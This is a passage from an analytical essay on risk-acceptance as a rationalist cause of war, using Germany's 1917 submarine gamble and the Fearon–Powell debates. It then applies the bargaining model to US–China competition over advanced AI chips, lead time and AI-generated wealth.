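The order of moves matters more. Suppose α is 1.25 and A can expect only 0.3 of the stake, so that A's leader is in danger and B's is safe. According to the theorem, A's leader gambles, which leaves him a 46 per cent chance of staying in office and B's leader a 71 per cent chance. If A got 0.55 in a settlement, their chances would be 76 and 81 per cent. Both leaders would prefer this, but only A can make offers, and if B rejects one, A no longer has the option to gamble. B therefore has no reason to accept less of the stake than it already expects. Goemans and Fey think their main findings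 would hold if both sides could make offers, but this war would probably not happen.

### Germany's decision of January 1917

Goemans and Fey apply the model to the First World War, with Britain as A and Germany as B. On 18 December 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked the warring governments to state their terms for peace. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, replied the next day with terms that included full reparation and the removal of Prussia's military caste. British leaders knew that Germany would find these terms unacceptable. On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines would attack merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

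For the model to hold, Germany's leaders must have needed more from the war than Britain's did. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the German parliament before the war, and the old elite was unwilling to share power with them. It hoped to reward the population with conquered land and to make the enemy pay for the war, because higher taxes might cause unrest. Britain's leaders could offer political rights instead. They began work on electoral reform in 1916, and the law of 1918 more than doubled the electorate.

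Expectations about the war also fit this explanation. Erich Ludendorff, one of the two men who led the German army, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war lasted. General William Robertson, Britain's chief of staff, told Lloyd George that Britain could win if it did the right things. The British cabinet learned on 28 December that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare, so the danger didn't come as a surprise.

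It is harder to show that the submarine campaign widened the range of outcomes without improving the average. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble, and Interior Minister Karl Helfferich had warned in August 1916 that it would lead to catastrophe. The military leaders privately expected war with America. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him what he expected by autumn if Germany didn't use its submarines.

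But naval officials also told the chancellor that submarines could weaken Britain enough to make it negotiate before America could intervene. Anyone who believed this would have expected the campaign to improve Germany's average result, so a risk-neutral leader who believed it would have launched the campaign too. The quotations show that German leaders knew the campaign could fail badly, but not whether its average result was better than that of continuing as before.

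Bethmann Hollweg's position does not fully fit the model. Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of the German parliament, wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he gave way on submarines. In the model, supporters judge a leader only by the outcome of the dispute, but the chancellor was in danger of losing office because he refused to gamble, before anyone could know the outcome.

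The evidence on Britain is thinner. Goemans and Fey document British confidence in victory and awareness of the submarine threat, but they quote no British leader who feared he would lose office over a compromise peace. A government that expected to win might have refused to buy off Germany for that reason alone.

Goemans and Fey consider two other explanations. The first is that Germany might have wanted to signal its resolve. But it had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so they doubt that Britain would have learned anything new from a third. The second is that German leaders might have distrusted any peace and wanted a stronger position for the next war. Yet Bethmann Hollweg was willing to restore Belgium conditionally in return for Germany's colonies, which could enrich German workers but would do little to help defend the country.

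Germany risked less than it seems if the United States would have entered the war anyway. Goemans and Fey find it implausible that the United States would have fought without the submarine campaign, because Wilson had just won re-election on a promise to stay out, and his government later gave the campaign as its first reason for fighting. They interpret Germany's offensives at Verdun in 1916 and on the Western Front in 1918 as gambles of the same kind. They acknowledge that they picked the case deliberately and that it can't replace a test on many wars.

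### Do insecure leaders start more wars?

Evidence from many countries doesn't support a simple rule that leaders in danger of losing office start wars. Chiozza and Goemans found in *Peace Through Insecurity* that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office increased. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to initiate conflict than those who could run again.

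The second finding is compatible with an S-shaped curve. A leader who is likely to win the next election is on the concave part and has a reason to avoid risk, and a final term removes that reason. The first finding is harder to reconcile with the model, though it isn't a direct test. A leader may be insecure because of a recession or a rival in the army, and a foreign gamble helps only if success abroad would win back enough supporters. The model's prediction is about leaders whose survival depends on the dispute itself, and researchers would have to know x<sub>0</sub> and both leaders' requirements to identify them.

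Fear of removal may also affect how long wars last. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a leader who knows more than the voters about the prospects of a foreign intervention. Voters can't tell whether a failed war was a reasonable decision or the work of an adventurous leader. If they remove leaders who fail, they discourage reckless wars, but they also give a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on in the hope of a recovery, which is called gambling for resurrection. In Goemans and Fey's model, the leader gambles even though everyone, including the voters, knows the expected outcome.

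Whether the gamble is worthwhile also depends on what happens to leaders after removal. In the example with α at 0.75, B's leader loses the gamble about 76 per cent of the time. If total defeat meant prison or execution while a moderate loss meant only retirement, the gamble would stop being worthwhile once the harm from the extra punishment reached about 0.3 times the value of keeping office. Germany's leaders may have seen little difference between total defeat and a moderate loss, because they feared that even an insufficient peace would bring revolution. Goemans and Fey leave such differences in punishment to later work.

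### Leaders who do not bear the costs

Powell's inefficiency puzzle is why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the costs of war. The puzzle changes if the people who choose war don't bear those costs. Immanuel Kant complained in 1795 that a ruler could go to war without giving up his banquets, hunts or country houses.

We can put this into the risk-neutral model by letting A's leader count only a fraction k<sub>A</sub> of the country's cost of war and gain b<sub>A</sub> from the war personally, for example in prestige. A's leader then accepts a share of at least p + b<sub>A</sub> − k<sub>A</sub>c<sub>A</sub>. With the same terms for B, a settlement that both leaders accept exists only if

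b<sub>A</sub> + b<sub>B</sub> ≤ k<sub>A</sub>c<sub>A</sub> + k<sub>B</sub>c<sub>B</sub>.

If neither leader personally bears any cost of war or gains anything from it, the range shrinks to the single division p, and both are indifferent between that division and war. A small personal gain from fighting is then enough to cause a war that is inefficient for both countries but not for the two leaders. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) studied how conflict affects leaders' time in office and concluded that war is not necessarily inefficient for leaders after the fact.

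If leaders ignore most of the costs of war, a slight liking for risk is also enough to close the bargaining range. For example, if war at even odds costs each side 0.2 but both leaders count only a twentieth of that, the range closes at a risk exponent of 1.03 instead of 1.74.

The people who do bear the costs of war could try to pay for peace. Davis argues in *War as a Redistributive Problem* that if a government can move money between groups at no cost, its choice between war and peace doesn't depend on who gains from war and who suffers. The government would take the better deal for the country as a whole and compensate those who had hoped to profit from fighting, even if they had a thousand times as much influence as the soldiers.

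In Davis's model, one group receives the proceeds of war and another receives the proceeds of peace. The government gives the war group a weight w relative to the other and then redistributes, but part of every transfer is lost, for instance to the costs of collecting taxes. Suppose w is 3 and half of every transfer is lost. Leaving aside the uncertainty of war, the government then prefers peace only if peace is worth at least 1.41 times as much to the country as war. In the example of two people dividing $100, where war was worth $30 to each, this government would accept no less than about $42. Its opponent would concede up to $70, so a deal would still be possible, but the bargaining range would be narrower.

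Losses in transfers don't always favour war. If the other group received only a quarter of any transfer from the war group, while the war group still received half of any transfer in the opposite direction, peace would have to be worth only 1.19 times as much as war. The government cares about both groups, so it gains less from a victory when less of the proceeds can reach the other group.

Britain's electoral reform in 1918 was a kind of side payment that rewarded workers with votes instead of conquered land. Germany's leaders could have offered something similar and accepted a less favourable peace, but they would have had to give away the power they were trying to keep. Their supporters also couldn't easily have secured peace by promising to keep them in office after a poor settlement. Goemans and Fey point out that such a promise isn't credible, because supporters have no reason to keep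 it once the leader has signed the settlement.

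## Whether risk-acceptance counts as a rationalist cause of war

Goemans and Fey present their model as a separate rationalist explanation for war, but other political scientists would classify a war like Germany's gamble of 1917 differently. Fearon accepts three reasons why rational states might fail to avoid war (private information, commitment problems and, with reservations, indivisible stakes) and assumes that states are not risk-acceptant. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, suggests that a high degree of risk-acceptance could be a fourth reason, and gives Attila the Hun as an example. Powell recognises only two, because he treats both indivisible stakes and risk-acceptance as commitment problems.

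They disagree partly because they are answering different questions:

- Can a rational government like risk?
- Does its liking for risk leave no deal that both sides prefer to war?
- Does this explain the war, or only assume a taste that would produce it?

### The compulsive gambler

Fearon sets risk-acceptance aside because he thinks a risk-acceptant leader resembles a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until the state and the regime are gone. Leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, so he doubts that many have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), he calls the assumption that states don't like risk "probably unproblematic in most applications".

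A state that fights five all-or-nothing wars at even odds has a 3 per cent chance of surviving them all. With a 70 per cent chance of winning each war, it would still have only a 17 per cent chance. But a state that fights just one war at even odds has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and the low survival rate of states that fight repeatedly is little help in judging whether that one war is worth fighting.

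Whether a leader keeps gambling on war depends on what is left to win. Suppose a state fights a series of neighbours, each as large as the state has become by then, with an even chance of winning each war and losing everything if defeated. Each victory doubles its territory, but the war destroys a tenth of the total, so five victories would make the state about 19 times its original size. If the leader's utility is the square of the territory, with no upper limit, each war multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62, and the leader never wants to stop. The same is true for any exponent above 1.18. This leader is Fearon's compulsive gambler. But a leader who wants only one particular province has no reason to keep gambling after winning it, however convex the utility curve is up to that point.

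Leaders who gamble compulsively could also cause many wars without lasting long. If 32 such leaders fight one war after another at even odds, against opponents who are not gamblers, on average only one survives five wars, but by then the group has fought 62. Few such leaders would be in power at any one time, yet they could account for a large share of all wars.

Wanting to keep power can itself be a reason to gamble. The insecure leader in Goemans and Fey's model is almost certain to fall without a gamble and has about a one-in-four chance of surviving with one. Goemans and Fey add two more German gambles to those already described, the attempts to foment revolution in Russia from 1915 and to send out the fleet in 1918. Each of the German gambles could have made sense to leaders who expected to fall without it, even though the whole series looks like compulsive gambling.

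In the 1996 paper, Fearon supports his assumption with the common presumption that leaders view elimination as very bad compared with gaining more territory. This argument is strongest when the state's survival is at stake. Suppose two leaders each value their state's survival at 0.6, and a share x of a disputed province adds 0.4x². At even odds, a war that eliminates the loser is worth less than 0.5 to each, so both prefer an even split of the province, which is worth 0.7. If the loser would lose only the province, the war is worth 0.8 minus its cost, so both prefer war to the even split when the cost is below 0.1.

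Hitler is difficult to use as evidence either way. Powell quotes a letter that Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war. Halifax saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. That could describe a leader who placed little value on partial gains, but it could also describe one with no taste for risk, if land in the east would have made Germany strong enough to demand more.

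Fearon's 1996 model describes the second possibility. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the current border determines each side's odds of winning a war. As long as small transfers of land change the odds only slightly, the states avoid war, sometimes through a long series of concessions. If a transfer changes the odds sharply, for example because the land lies across a river or a mountain range, even risk-neutral states can go to war. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example of a stake that affects future bargaining power.

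### A preference like any other

Fearon seems reluctant to call a risk-acceptant leader rational, since he discusses what would follow "even if we admitted" that such a leader was. Expected utility theory gives no reason for this reluctance, because a leader with a convex utility curve can rank gambles as consistently as one with a concave curve. O'Neill points out that one can call Khrushchev risk-acceptant and Brezhnev risk-averse without implying that either was less rational. For him, this is part of the concept's appeal, because it lets leaders differ in how they make decisions while still calculating how to reach their goals.

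Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility theory of war treats risk attitudes as ordinary preferences. Morrow (1985), in *A Continuous-Outcome Expected Utility Theory of War*, generalised that theory to a continuous range of outcomes, and Fearon credits him with introducing the idea of a bargaining range. Morrow also found that a state can rationally raise or lower its minimum terms after fighting starts, so a change in demands doesn't show that a leader was irrational before or after the change.

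Fearon's definition of rationality restricts beliefs more than tastes. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. If two governments have the same information about a coming war but disagree about the odds because the world is complicated, he attributes the disagreement to bounded rationality and doesn't count it as a rationalist explanation. He has no comparable rule for how much a government should value half a province. His standard therefore allows a rational government to be risk-acceptant but rules out some kinds of optimism.

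The comparison with compulsive gambling makes risk-acceptance seem less rational than it is. A compulsive gambler may want to stop and be unable to, but there is no such conflict in a leader who prefers an even chance of the whole stake to a certain half and would still prefer it after careful thought.

### Whether any deal would do

Fearon holds that a rationalist explanation has to show why states can't find an outcome that both prefer to fighting. Risk-acceptance meets this requirement when it eliminates the bargaining range, because there is then no division of the stake that both states prefer to war. Fearon accepts indivisible stakes as a logically tenable explanation for the same reason. To be consistent, he should give risk-acceptance the same status and treat how common it is as an empirical question.

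Fearon also rejects the conventional view that some wars are "wanted", meaning that no settlement exists that both sides prefer to fighting. That view is right for two states with an empty bargaining range if a settlement means a division of the stake that involves no chance.

Powell replies that both states would still prefer a costless lottery to war, and that they fight because nobody can enforce the lottery's result. The following table shows what happens to two evenly matched states that agree on the odds and would each lose 0.1 in utility by fighting.

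| | An outside power enforces agreements | Nobody enforces agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are risk-neutral | Peace, with a division | Peace, with a division |
| Both states have a risk exponent of 2 | Peace, with a lottery | War |

War in this example requires both a liking for risk and a lack of enforcement. Powell is therefore right that this war involves a commitment problem, but attributing it to the states' preferences is equally correct. Almost no states have an outside power to enforce their agreements, so the lack of enforcement can't explain why one pair fights and another doesn't. In this example, the pairs differ in their attitude to risk.

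Powell himself warns against using "commitment problem" as a catch-all label. He writes that the concept explains nothing if the cases it covers have only states' inability to bind themselves in common. He wants a few basic mechanisms to account for many wars, and the main one he proposes is a large, rapid shift in power. War follows when the shift between periods is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after each side receives what it could secure by fighting.

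Risk-acceptance shares a label with preventive war but does not fit this mechanism. In the example, war is worth 0.4 to each state, so by Powell's formula the surplus is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and power doesn't shift. The formula gives no reason for war, yet the states fight. The formula assumes that the value of a share is proportional to its size, so that whatever one side gives up, the other gains. This is not true of states with convex utility.

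Goemans and Fey say that the commitment problem in their model is between a leader and their supporters, not between two opposing leaders. If supporters could commit to keeping a leader after a poor settlement, the leader would gain nothing by gambling on war and would settle to avoid its costs.

But an enforceable lottery between the two countries would also prevent the fighting, as long as war has a cost. War can therefore occur in this model only if commitments are missing both inside the country and between the two countries.

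Explaining a war by how it benefits leaders at their citizens' expense is not rationalist in Fearon's narrow sense, because he treats each state as a single actor. He says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. He still considers such wars very important in practice.

Whether a liking for risk leaves no acceptable deal therefore depends on whether an enforceable lottery counts as one.

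### Explaining a war by a taste

Even if a preference for risk is rational and leaves no division that both states would accept, it may be a poor explanation of war. Suppose two similar states have even odds of winning. A risk exponent above 1.74 accounts for a war that costs each state 0.2, and one above 4.32 accounts for a war that costs each 0.45. For any such war that costs each state less than 0.5, some exponent is high enough to account for it. If the war is the only evidence that the states liked risk, saying they fought because they liked risk adds nothing to the fact that they fought.

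Bueno de Mesquita avoids this circularity by estimating risk attitudes from alliances instead of from the decision to fight. Wagner (1984), in *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, criticizes the first version of his theory, before Bueno de Mesquita added concave and convex utility. Wagner argues that the theory doesn't follow from its assumptions, and that what Bueno de Mesquita tested is more plausibly a version of a theory he claims to have discredited. If so, the apparently impressive results don't support an explanation based on risk attitudes.

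We could also explain where the taste for risk comes from. Movsisyan complains that models of war routinely treat attitudes to risk as fixed personal attributes unrelated to the bargaining. Goemans and Fey make the same complaint about models with a "taste" parameter, and derive the convex part of their curve from a leader's need for support. A historian could test their explanation by looking for a leader in danger of removal, supporters who need more than the war is likely to bring, and an opponent who would risk losing office by conceding enough to prevent the gamble. A risk exponent alone doesn't identify any of these conditions. Increasing returns to land, as in the irrigated valley, would be another source of convexity that an outsider could check.

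All rationalist explanations of war make some assumption about preferences. Goemans and Fey assume that leaders care only about office. Fearon's guarantee of a peaceful settlement assumes that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Private information about resolve is largely about how much a state values the prize. Assuming risk-acceptance is no worse in principle, but the assumption needs evidence from outside the war it is meant to explain.

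Gartzke instead objects that a taste for risk does not explain why states ever stop fighting. If states fight because they like risk, they should fight continually unless something else changes their taste, and that other factor would be the real explanation. He compares war to a poker game in which an official burns part of every player's holdings after each round. People play ordinary poker partly for fun, but players in this game would want to settle their accounts quickly.

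Fighting can end a war caused by risk-acceptance without changing either side's taste for risk. Suppose two states each have a utility exponent of 2, even odds of winning and war costs of 0.2, so each needs 55 per cent of the stake to stay at peace. If a campaign raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, A will settle for 77 per cent. War is now worth nothing to B, so B will concede anything and peace is possible. At even odds, they could also make peace if the cost of continuing rose to more than 0.25 each. The war also ends if one side is eliminated, since the winner has nothing more to gain from the loser.

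Risk-acceptance has the testable implication that two risk-acceptant states in a balanced war could keep fighting even if they agreed completely about the odds of winning. When a war instead results from disagreement about the odds, the two sides should become more willing to settle as they learn the truth.

### Diagnosing a refusal to settle

When two governments refuse to settle, we can ask what change in their situation would make them agree. Suppose two similar governments each reject half of a disputed stake. Each government's true chance of winning is even, and war costs each 0.1, except where a government enjoys fighting. The table shows how a government would value its options under five explanations for the refusal.

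| Why it rejects half the stake | War | Half, with enforcement | Coin toss, with enforcement | What would end the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks it has an 80% chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Agreement on the odds |
| It expects its opponent to grow stronger | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | An enforceable treaty |
| It has a risk exponent of 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | An enforceable lottery |
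| Nobody can divide the stake | 0.40 | impossible | 0.50 | An enforceable lottery |
| It enjoys fighting more than it minds the losses | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None of these |

If two governments would settle once they agreed on the odds of winning, the cause of war is optimism. Optimism is a rationalist cause in Fearon's sense only if the governments disagree because they have different information. It makes sense to ask about the odds before asking about enforcement, because enforcement doesn't solve this problem. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power, and that a government may take a calculated risk of war even when contracts are enforceable.

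Long wars provide some evidence against misjudgment as the explanation, since it is hard to misjudge an opponent for years. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years, fighters on both sides typically understand each other's capabilities and resolve. Powell takes this as a reason to look for commitment problems. Risk-acceptance would also be consistent with long wars, so we can't tell from a war's length which explanation is right.

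If both sides would accept some division once it could be enforced, the cause of war is an ordinary commitment problem. In the second row, suppose the opponent's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8. It will then demand at least 0.7 of the stake, leaving at most 0.3, so a government that cares enough about the future fights now for 0.4. That government would accept half if the border were guaranteed to stay there. The risk-acceptant government would refuse half even with that guarantee.

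If both governments would accept an enforceable lottery with the same odds as war, but no enforceable division satisfies both, the cause is either a liking for risk or an indivisible stake. We can tell these apart by offering one government more than half. The government whose utility function has an exponent of 2 will accept 64 per cent, but no such share can be offered if the stake is indivisible, like a throne. Offering money is another test. In 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The payment would have divided the island's value between the two countries, which were not going to partition the island itself. Fearon suspects that when such deals fail, the obstacle is usually domestic politics, not the nature of the stake. Governments since the rise of nationalism have found it harder to trade territory than eighteenth-century princes did.

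A government that refuses even the lottery may enjoy the fighting, or its leader may profit from the war personally.

A leader may accept the lottery but reject a treaty. If a guarantee of staying in office would change that choice, the taste for risk comes from domestic politics. Otherwise, the leader may have a gambler's temperament, or half of the stake may be worth little to the country.

Goemans and Fey's case about Germany in 1917 is weakest on whether the two sides agreed on the odds. If Germany's leaders believed the navy's forecast, their optimism could explain the submarine campaign even if they were not risk-acceptant.

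Goemans and Fey suggest that the same mechanism may have brought the United States into the Second World War. The political scientist Scott Sagan attributes the attack on Pearl Harbor to miscalculation, because he thinks the United States provoked Japan unintentionally. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know whether American leaders would have offered better terms if they had been certain that Japan would otherwise attack. If so, the war came from poor information about what Japan would do. If not, they preferred facing Japan's gamble to making the concessions needed to prevent it.

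## What a share of advanced AI is worth to a state

Many officials and researchers expect the country that leads in artificial intelligence to gain a large advantage in wealth and military power. Whether the United States and China could settle their rivalry over AI depends on how each values an outcome between winning and losing. If two states were fighting over a province, that outcome would be a border running through it. With AI, we first have to decide what the two governments would divide, because a state may value half of one thing highly and half of another hardly at all.

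### Chips, models, months and money

Computing power is the easiest part of advanced AI to count, and the American and Chinese governments already bargain over it. The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence from the American company Nvidia is the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. A treaty could fix a ratio of chips, as the 1922 naval treaty did for battleships.

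Each additional chip probably adds less than the one before. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls by about the same proportion each time the computing power used to train it grows tenfold. The first thousand chips therefore improve a model more than the next thousand. But if a country needs some minimum number of chips to train a competitive model, the curve relating its chips to their value is convex up to that minimum.

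Access to finished models hardly needs dividing. A model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so the United States and China can both have the whole of it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China already promotes open-source AI to the rest of the world. But only one country can have exclusive access to a given model.

Lead time is the number of months by which one country's best AI is ahead of the other's. One side gains only what the other loses, and an even split means neither is ahead. The wealth that AI produces, by contrast, can grow, and one government can transfer part of it to another.

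Changing what the states divide can create or remove a deal because it changes which settlements are available, but measuring the same settlements in different units can't.

### Convex in lead time, concave in wealth

Suppose a country's final wealth depends on its position relative to its rival when AI matures. Its wealth is 1 if it is a year behind, 4 if it is level, and 16 if it is a year ahead. Both governments value wealth at its square root, a concave function.

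| Final position | Wealth | Square root of wealth | Utility on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year behind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A year ahead | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Being level is halfway between the extremes in lead time but has a utility of only 0.33, so both governments are risk-acceptant over lead time. A wealth of 8.5 is halfway between the extremes in wealth and has a utility of 0.64, so the same governments are risk-averse over wealth.

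Now suppose they can fight or race without limits. Each then has an even chance of ending a year ahead or a year behind and loses 0.1 in utility either way, which makes the contest worth 0.4 to each. If they can bargain only over lead time, each will insist on being at least seven weeks ahead of the other, so the bargaining range is empty.

If the two countries can bargain over wealth, they could let one take the year's lead and share the proceeds, without any change in either government's taste for wealth. Together they would have 17. Each needs only 4.8 to prefer the deal to the contest, so both would accept any division that gives each of them between 4.8 and 12.2.

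The example assumes that a leader and a laggard together produce 17, compared with 8 for two equals. This is a form of increasing returns, like the valley that needs a single irrigation network. If two equal countries could produce 8.5 each, they would have no reason to gamble on lead time either.

Sharing the proceeds also requires the leading country to pay its rival. A country with a year's lead in AI may be strong enough to keep all 16, and its rival can foresee this. Without a way to enforce the payment, the two governments can only divide the months of lead, so the convex curve matters again.

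### A lead that becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a machine far more capable than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. He thought this more likely if AI took days, rather than decades, to go from human level to far beyond it. Such a threshold seems to make utility convex, since extending a lead just past it raises the gain from little to everything.

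The effect depends on where governments believe the threshold is. Suppose a government cares only about whether its lead becomes decisive, and can choose between a certain six-month lead and a coin toss between no lead and a one-year lead.

| Lead needed for dominance | Chance of dominance with six months for certain | Chance with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0% | 50% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% |
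| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months | 50% | 50% |

The government gambles only if it is fairly sure that the threshold lies beyond the leads on offer, because the threshold produces convexity only in that case. If the government has no idea where the threshold is, every extra month of lead is worth the same to it, and it is risk-neutral.

The other side's lead can become decisive too. A government therefore compares three outcomes: dominating, being dominated, and a balance in which neither happens. If dominating has a utility of 1, being dominated 0 and the balance 0.8, the government would refuse any gamble with less than an 80 per cent chance of dominance. Two such governments value the balance at 1.6 between them, well above the total of 1 that guarantees a settlement. If each values it at only 0.3, they will gamble at even odds unless the contest itself lowers each one's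 utility by at least 0.2.

So a decisive threshold doesn't determine whether the curve is concave or convex. A government that mainly fears domination has a concave curve, even if it fully accepts Bostrom's claims about the advantage. A government that thinks the balance can't last values it less. But if it expects an equal chance of dominating or being dominated when the balance ends, the balance is still worth 0.5, and the government is risk-neutral.

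The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The Soviet Union remained independent throughout the four-year American monopoly. Advanced AI might give its owner more ways to use a lead than a small stock of bombs did, but the lead would probably have to last long enough for the owner to build and deploy something with it.

Leads in AI models have sometimes been much shorter. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported to be about as good as o1. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the usual gap, and officials and analysts describe the gap in 2026 differently. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire,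 a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The gap seems longer in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind".

A short lead could still be decisive if it brought one capability that the other side could not withstand. Breaking the encryption that protects banks and armies might be one. American AI companies have made discoveries with implications for the security of current encryption, but US officials judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The White House also pointed out that the government has long encouraged moving to encryption that would withstand quantum computers. If the other side can see such a capability coming, it has time to prepare, which makes the capability less decisive.

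### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead might also grow by itself. If AI does part of the research that produces better AI, the leading country can use its better system to speed up its research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

The ratio of a leader's AI capability to its rival's grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last. If capability in both countries doubles every six months, a country with a six-month lead has twice its rival's capability now and will still have twice as much in ten years. In a simple model, capability A has a percentage growth rate proportional to A<sup>φ</sup>. When φ is zero, growth is exponential. When φ is positive, growth accelerates and capability becomes infinite at a finite date. When φ is negative, research gets harder faster than AI helps with it, and the ratio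 shrinks towards 1.

With φ = 1, capability is inversely proportional to the time left until the runaway date. A rival six months behind then falls back as follows:

| Time until the leader's runaway date | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 |

No real process would follow this curve to the end, because computers and experiments take time. But the curve does show that a six-month lead can be a minor advantage in one year and an enormous one two years later.

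Evidence that AI contributes to AI research does not yet show that φ is positive. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to run one frequent calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time. AI's total contribution to research includes much more than this one improvement and is probably far larger by now. But even if AI did most of the work in a laboratory, we would still need to know whether progress had sped up as a result, and whether it sped up again after the next improvement.

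Two things could limit the leader's advantage. First, if research depends on experiments that use many chips, better ideas alone won't keep shortening the doubling time. Second, a follower that obtains the leader's model or learns its methods can skip some of the research, so the leader's extra speed helps both countries. Export controls on chips slow the follower's experiments but do less to stop it from copying ideas.

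Even a growing ratio need not make a state risk-acceptant. Suppose each country's power is its share of the two countries' combined AI capability, and capability doubles every six months. A country six months behind has a third of the power, a level country has half, and a country six months ahead has two thirds. Each further month of lead adds less to the leader's share. The two shares always add up to 1, so if each government values its position at its share of power, there is always a settlement that both prefer to a costly contest, as there is between two risk-neutral states. This also holds when φ is above zero, because the shares move faster but still add up to 1.

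The feedback argument can therefore empty the bargaining range only when combined with one of the other arguments. Feedback could push a country past a decisive threshold, or it could make an unequal pair of countries much more productive in total than an equal pair, as in the example with 17 and 8.

### Markets with one winner

AI might also be a market in which the best product takes nearly all the sales. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 how small differences in talent can produce large differences in income when one performer can serve a whole market. Software can also serve a whole market, since reaching another million customers requires no new invention. A company with a slight lead in AI could therefore earn far more than its closest rival.

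But a country's payoff from AI differs from a company's. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to users in each of two countries and costs nothing to run. If one country's company is the only supplier, it charges users in each country 60 a year and makes a profit of 120. If each country has an equally good company, competition drives the price to nearly zero and neither company makes a profit. A company therefore earns no more by being level than by losing, which makes its payoff as convex as possible.

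The payoffs to the two countries differ from those to their companies. The country with the monopoly gets 160, made up of 100 at home, since what its users pay stays in the country, and 60 from abroad. The other country gets 40. If the companies are evenly matched, users in each country get the full 100, which is halfway between 40 and 160. A government that counts its users' gains along with its companies' profits is therefore risk-neutral over the same three outcomes. Its curve would be convex only if it cared much more about the companies than about their customers.

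The market of 2026 also has more than one winner. The White House negotiated its voluntary safety accord with SpaceXSI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and free Chinese models limit what any developer can charge. Governments can keep the market divided even if customers would all choose the same supplier. A government that wants its own AI industry can keep foreign products out, and Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

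### When there is enough for both

The best argument for concavity starts from how much wealth advanced AI might create. The engineer Eric Drexler calls his version "Paretotopia", after Pareto improvements, which are changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that if resources grow many times over, the difference between a large share and everything becomes small compared with what each side gains from the growth. A state that fought for the rest would then risk a great deal to gain little.

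We can see the effect with logarithmic utility, where each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Suppose both countries have a wealth of 1 today and enter a costless contest with even odds. The winner takes all the growth, and the loser stays at 1.

| Total wealth after the growth | Smallest share a country would accept instead of the contest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

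If the total is a hundred times as large, the two countries need only about 20 per cent of it between them, and the bargaining range covers the remaining 80 per cent. If the loser could also lose what it has today, both would accept even less.

A government may not think about wealth in this way. If it wants to be the strongest power, multiplying both countries' wealth by a hundred brings it no closer to that goal, because only one country can be the strongest. Wealth also buys weapons, so a government that would accept a tenth of the new wealth for its citizens' sake may still want half so that it can defend itself.

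Caring about rank doesn't by itself produce a convex curve, though. Whether it does depends on how the government sees a tie. A tie satisfies two governments that want above all not to be second, but if each insists on being first, both will count a tie as a defeat and no division of rank can satisfy them both.

Some aims also have no natural limit. A government that wanted to settle other planets or keep its ideology dominant for centuries could find a use for all the wealth there is. If each additional unit of wealth advanced such an aim as much as the last, the government's utility curve would be a straight line. The curve would be convex only if the government needed nearly all the wealth before it could achieve much of its aim.

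Concern for survival, like abundance, tends to make states risk-averse about their share of advanced AI. If leaders fear being dominated through AI as much as Fearon presumes they fear elimination, a state's utility rises most steeply when its share is small, because a small increase can then secure its independence. A state that is safely independent has little reason to gamble for more.

### What Washington and Beijing want

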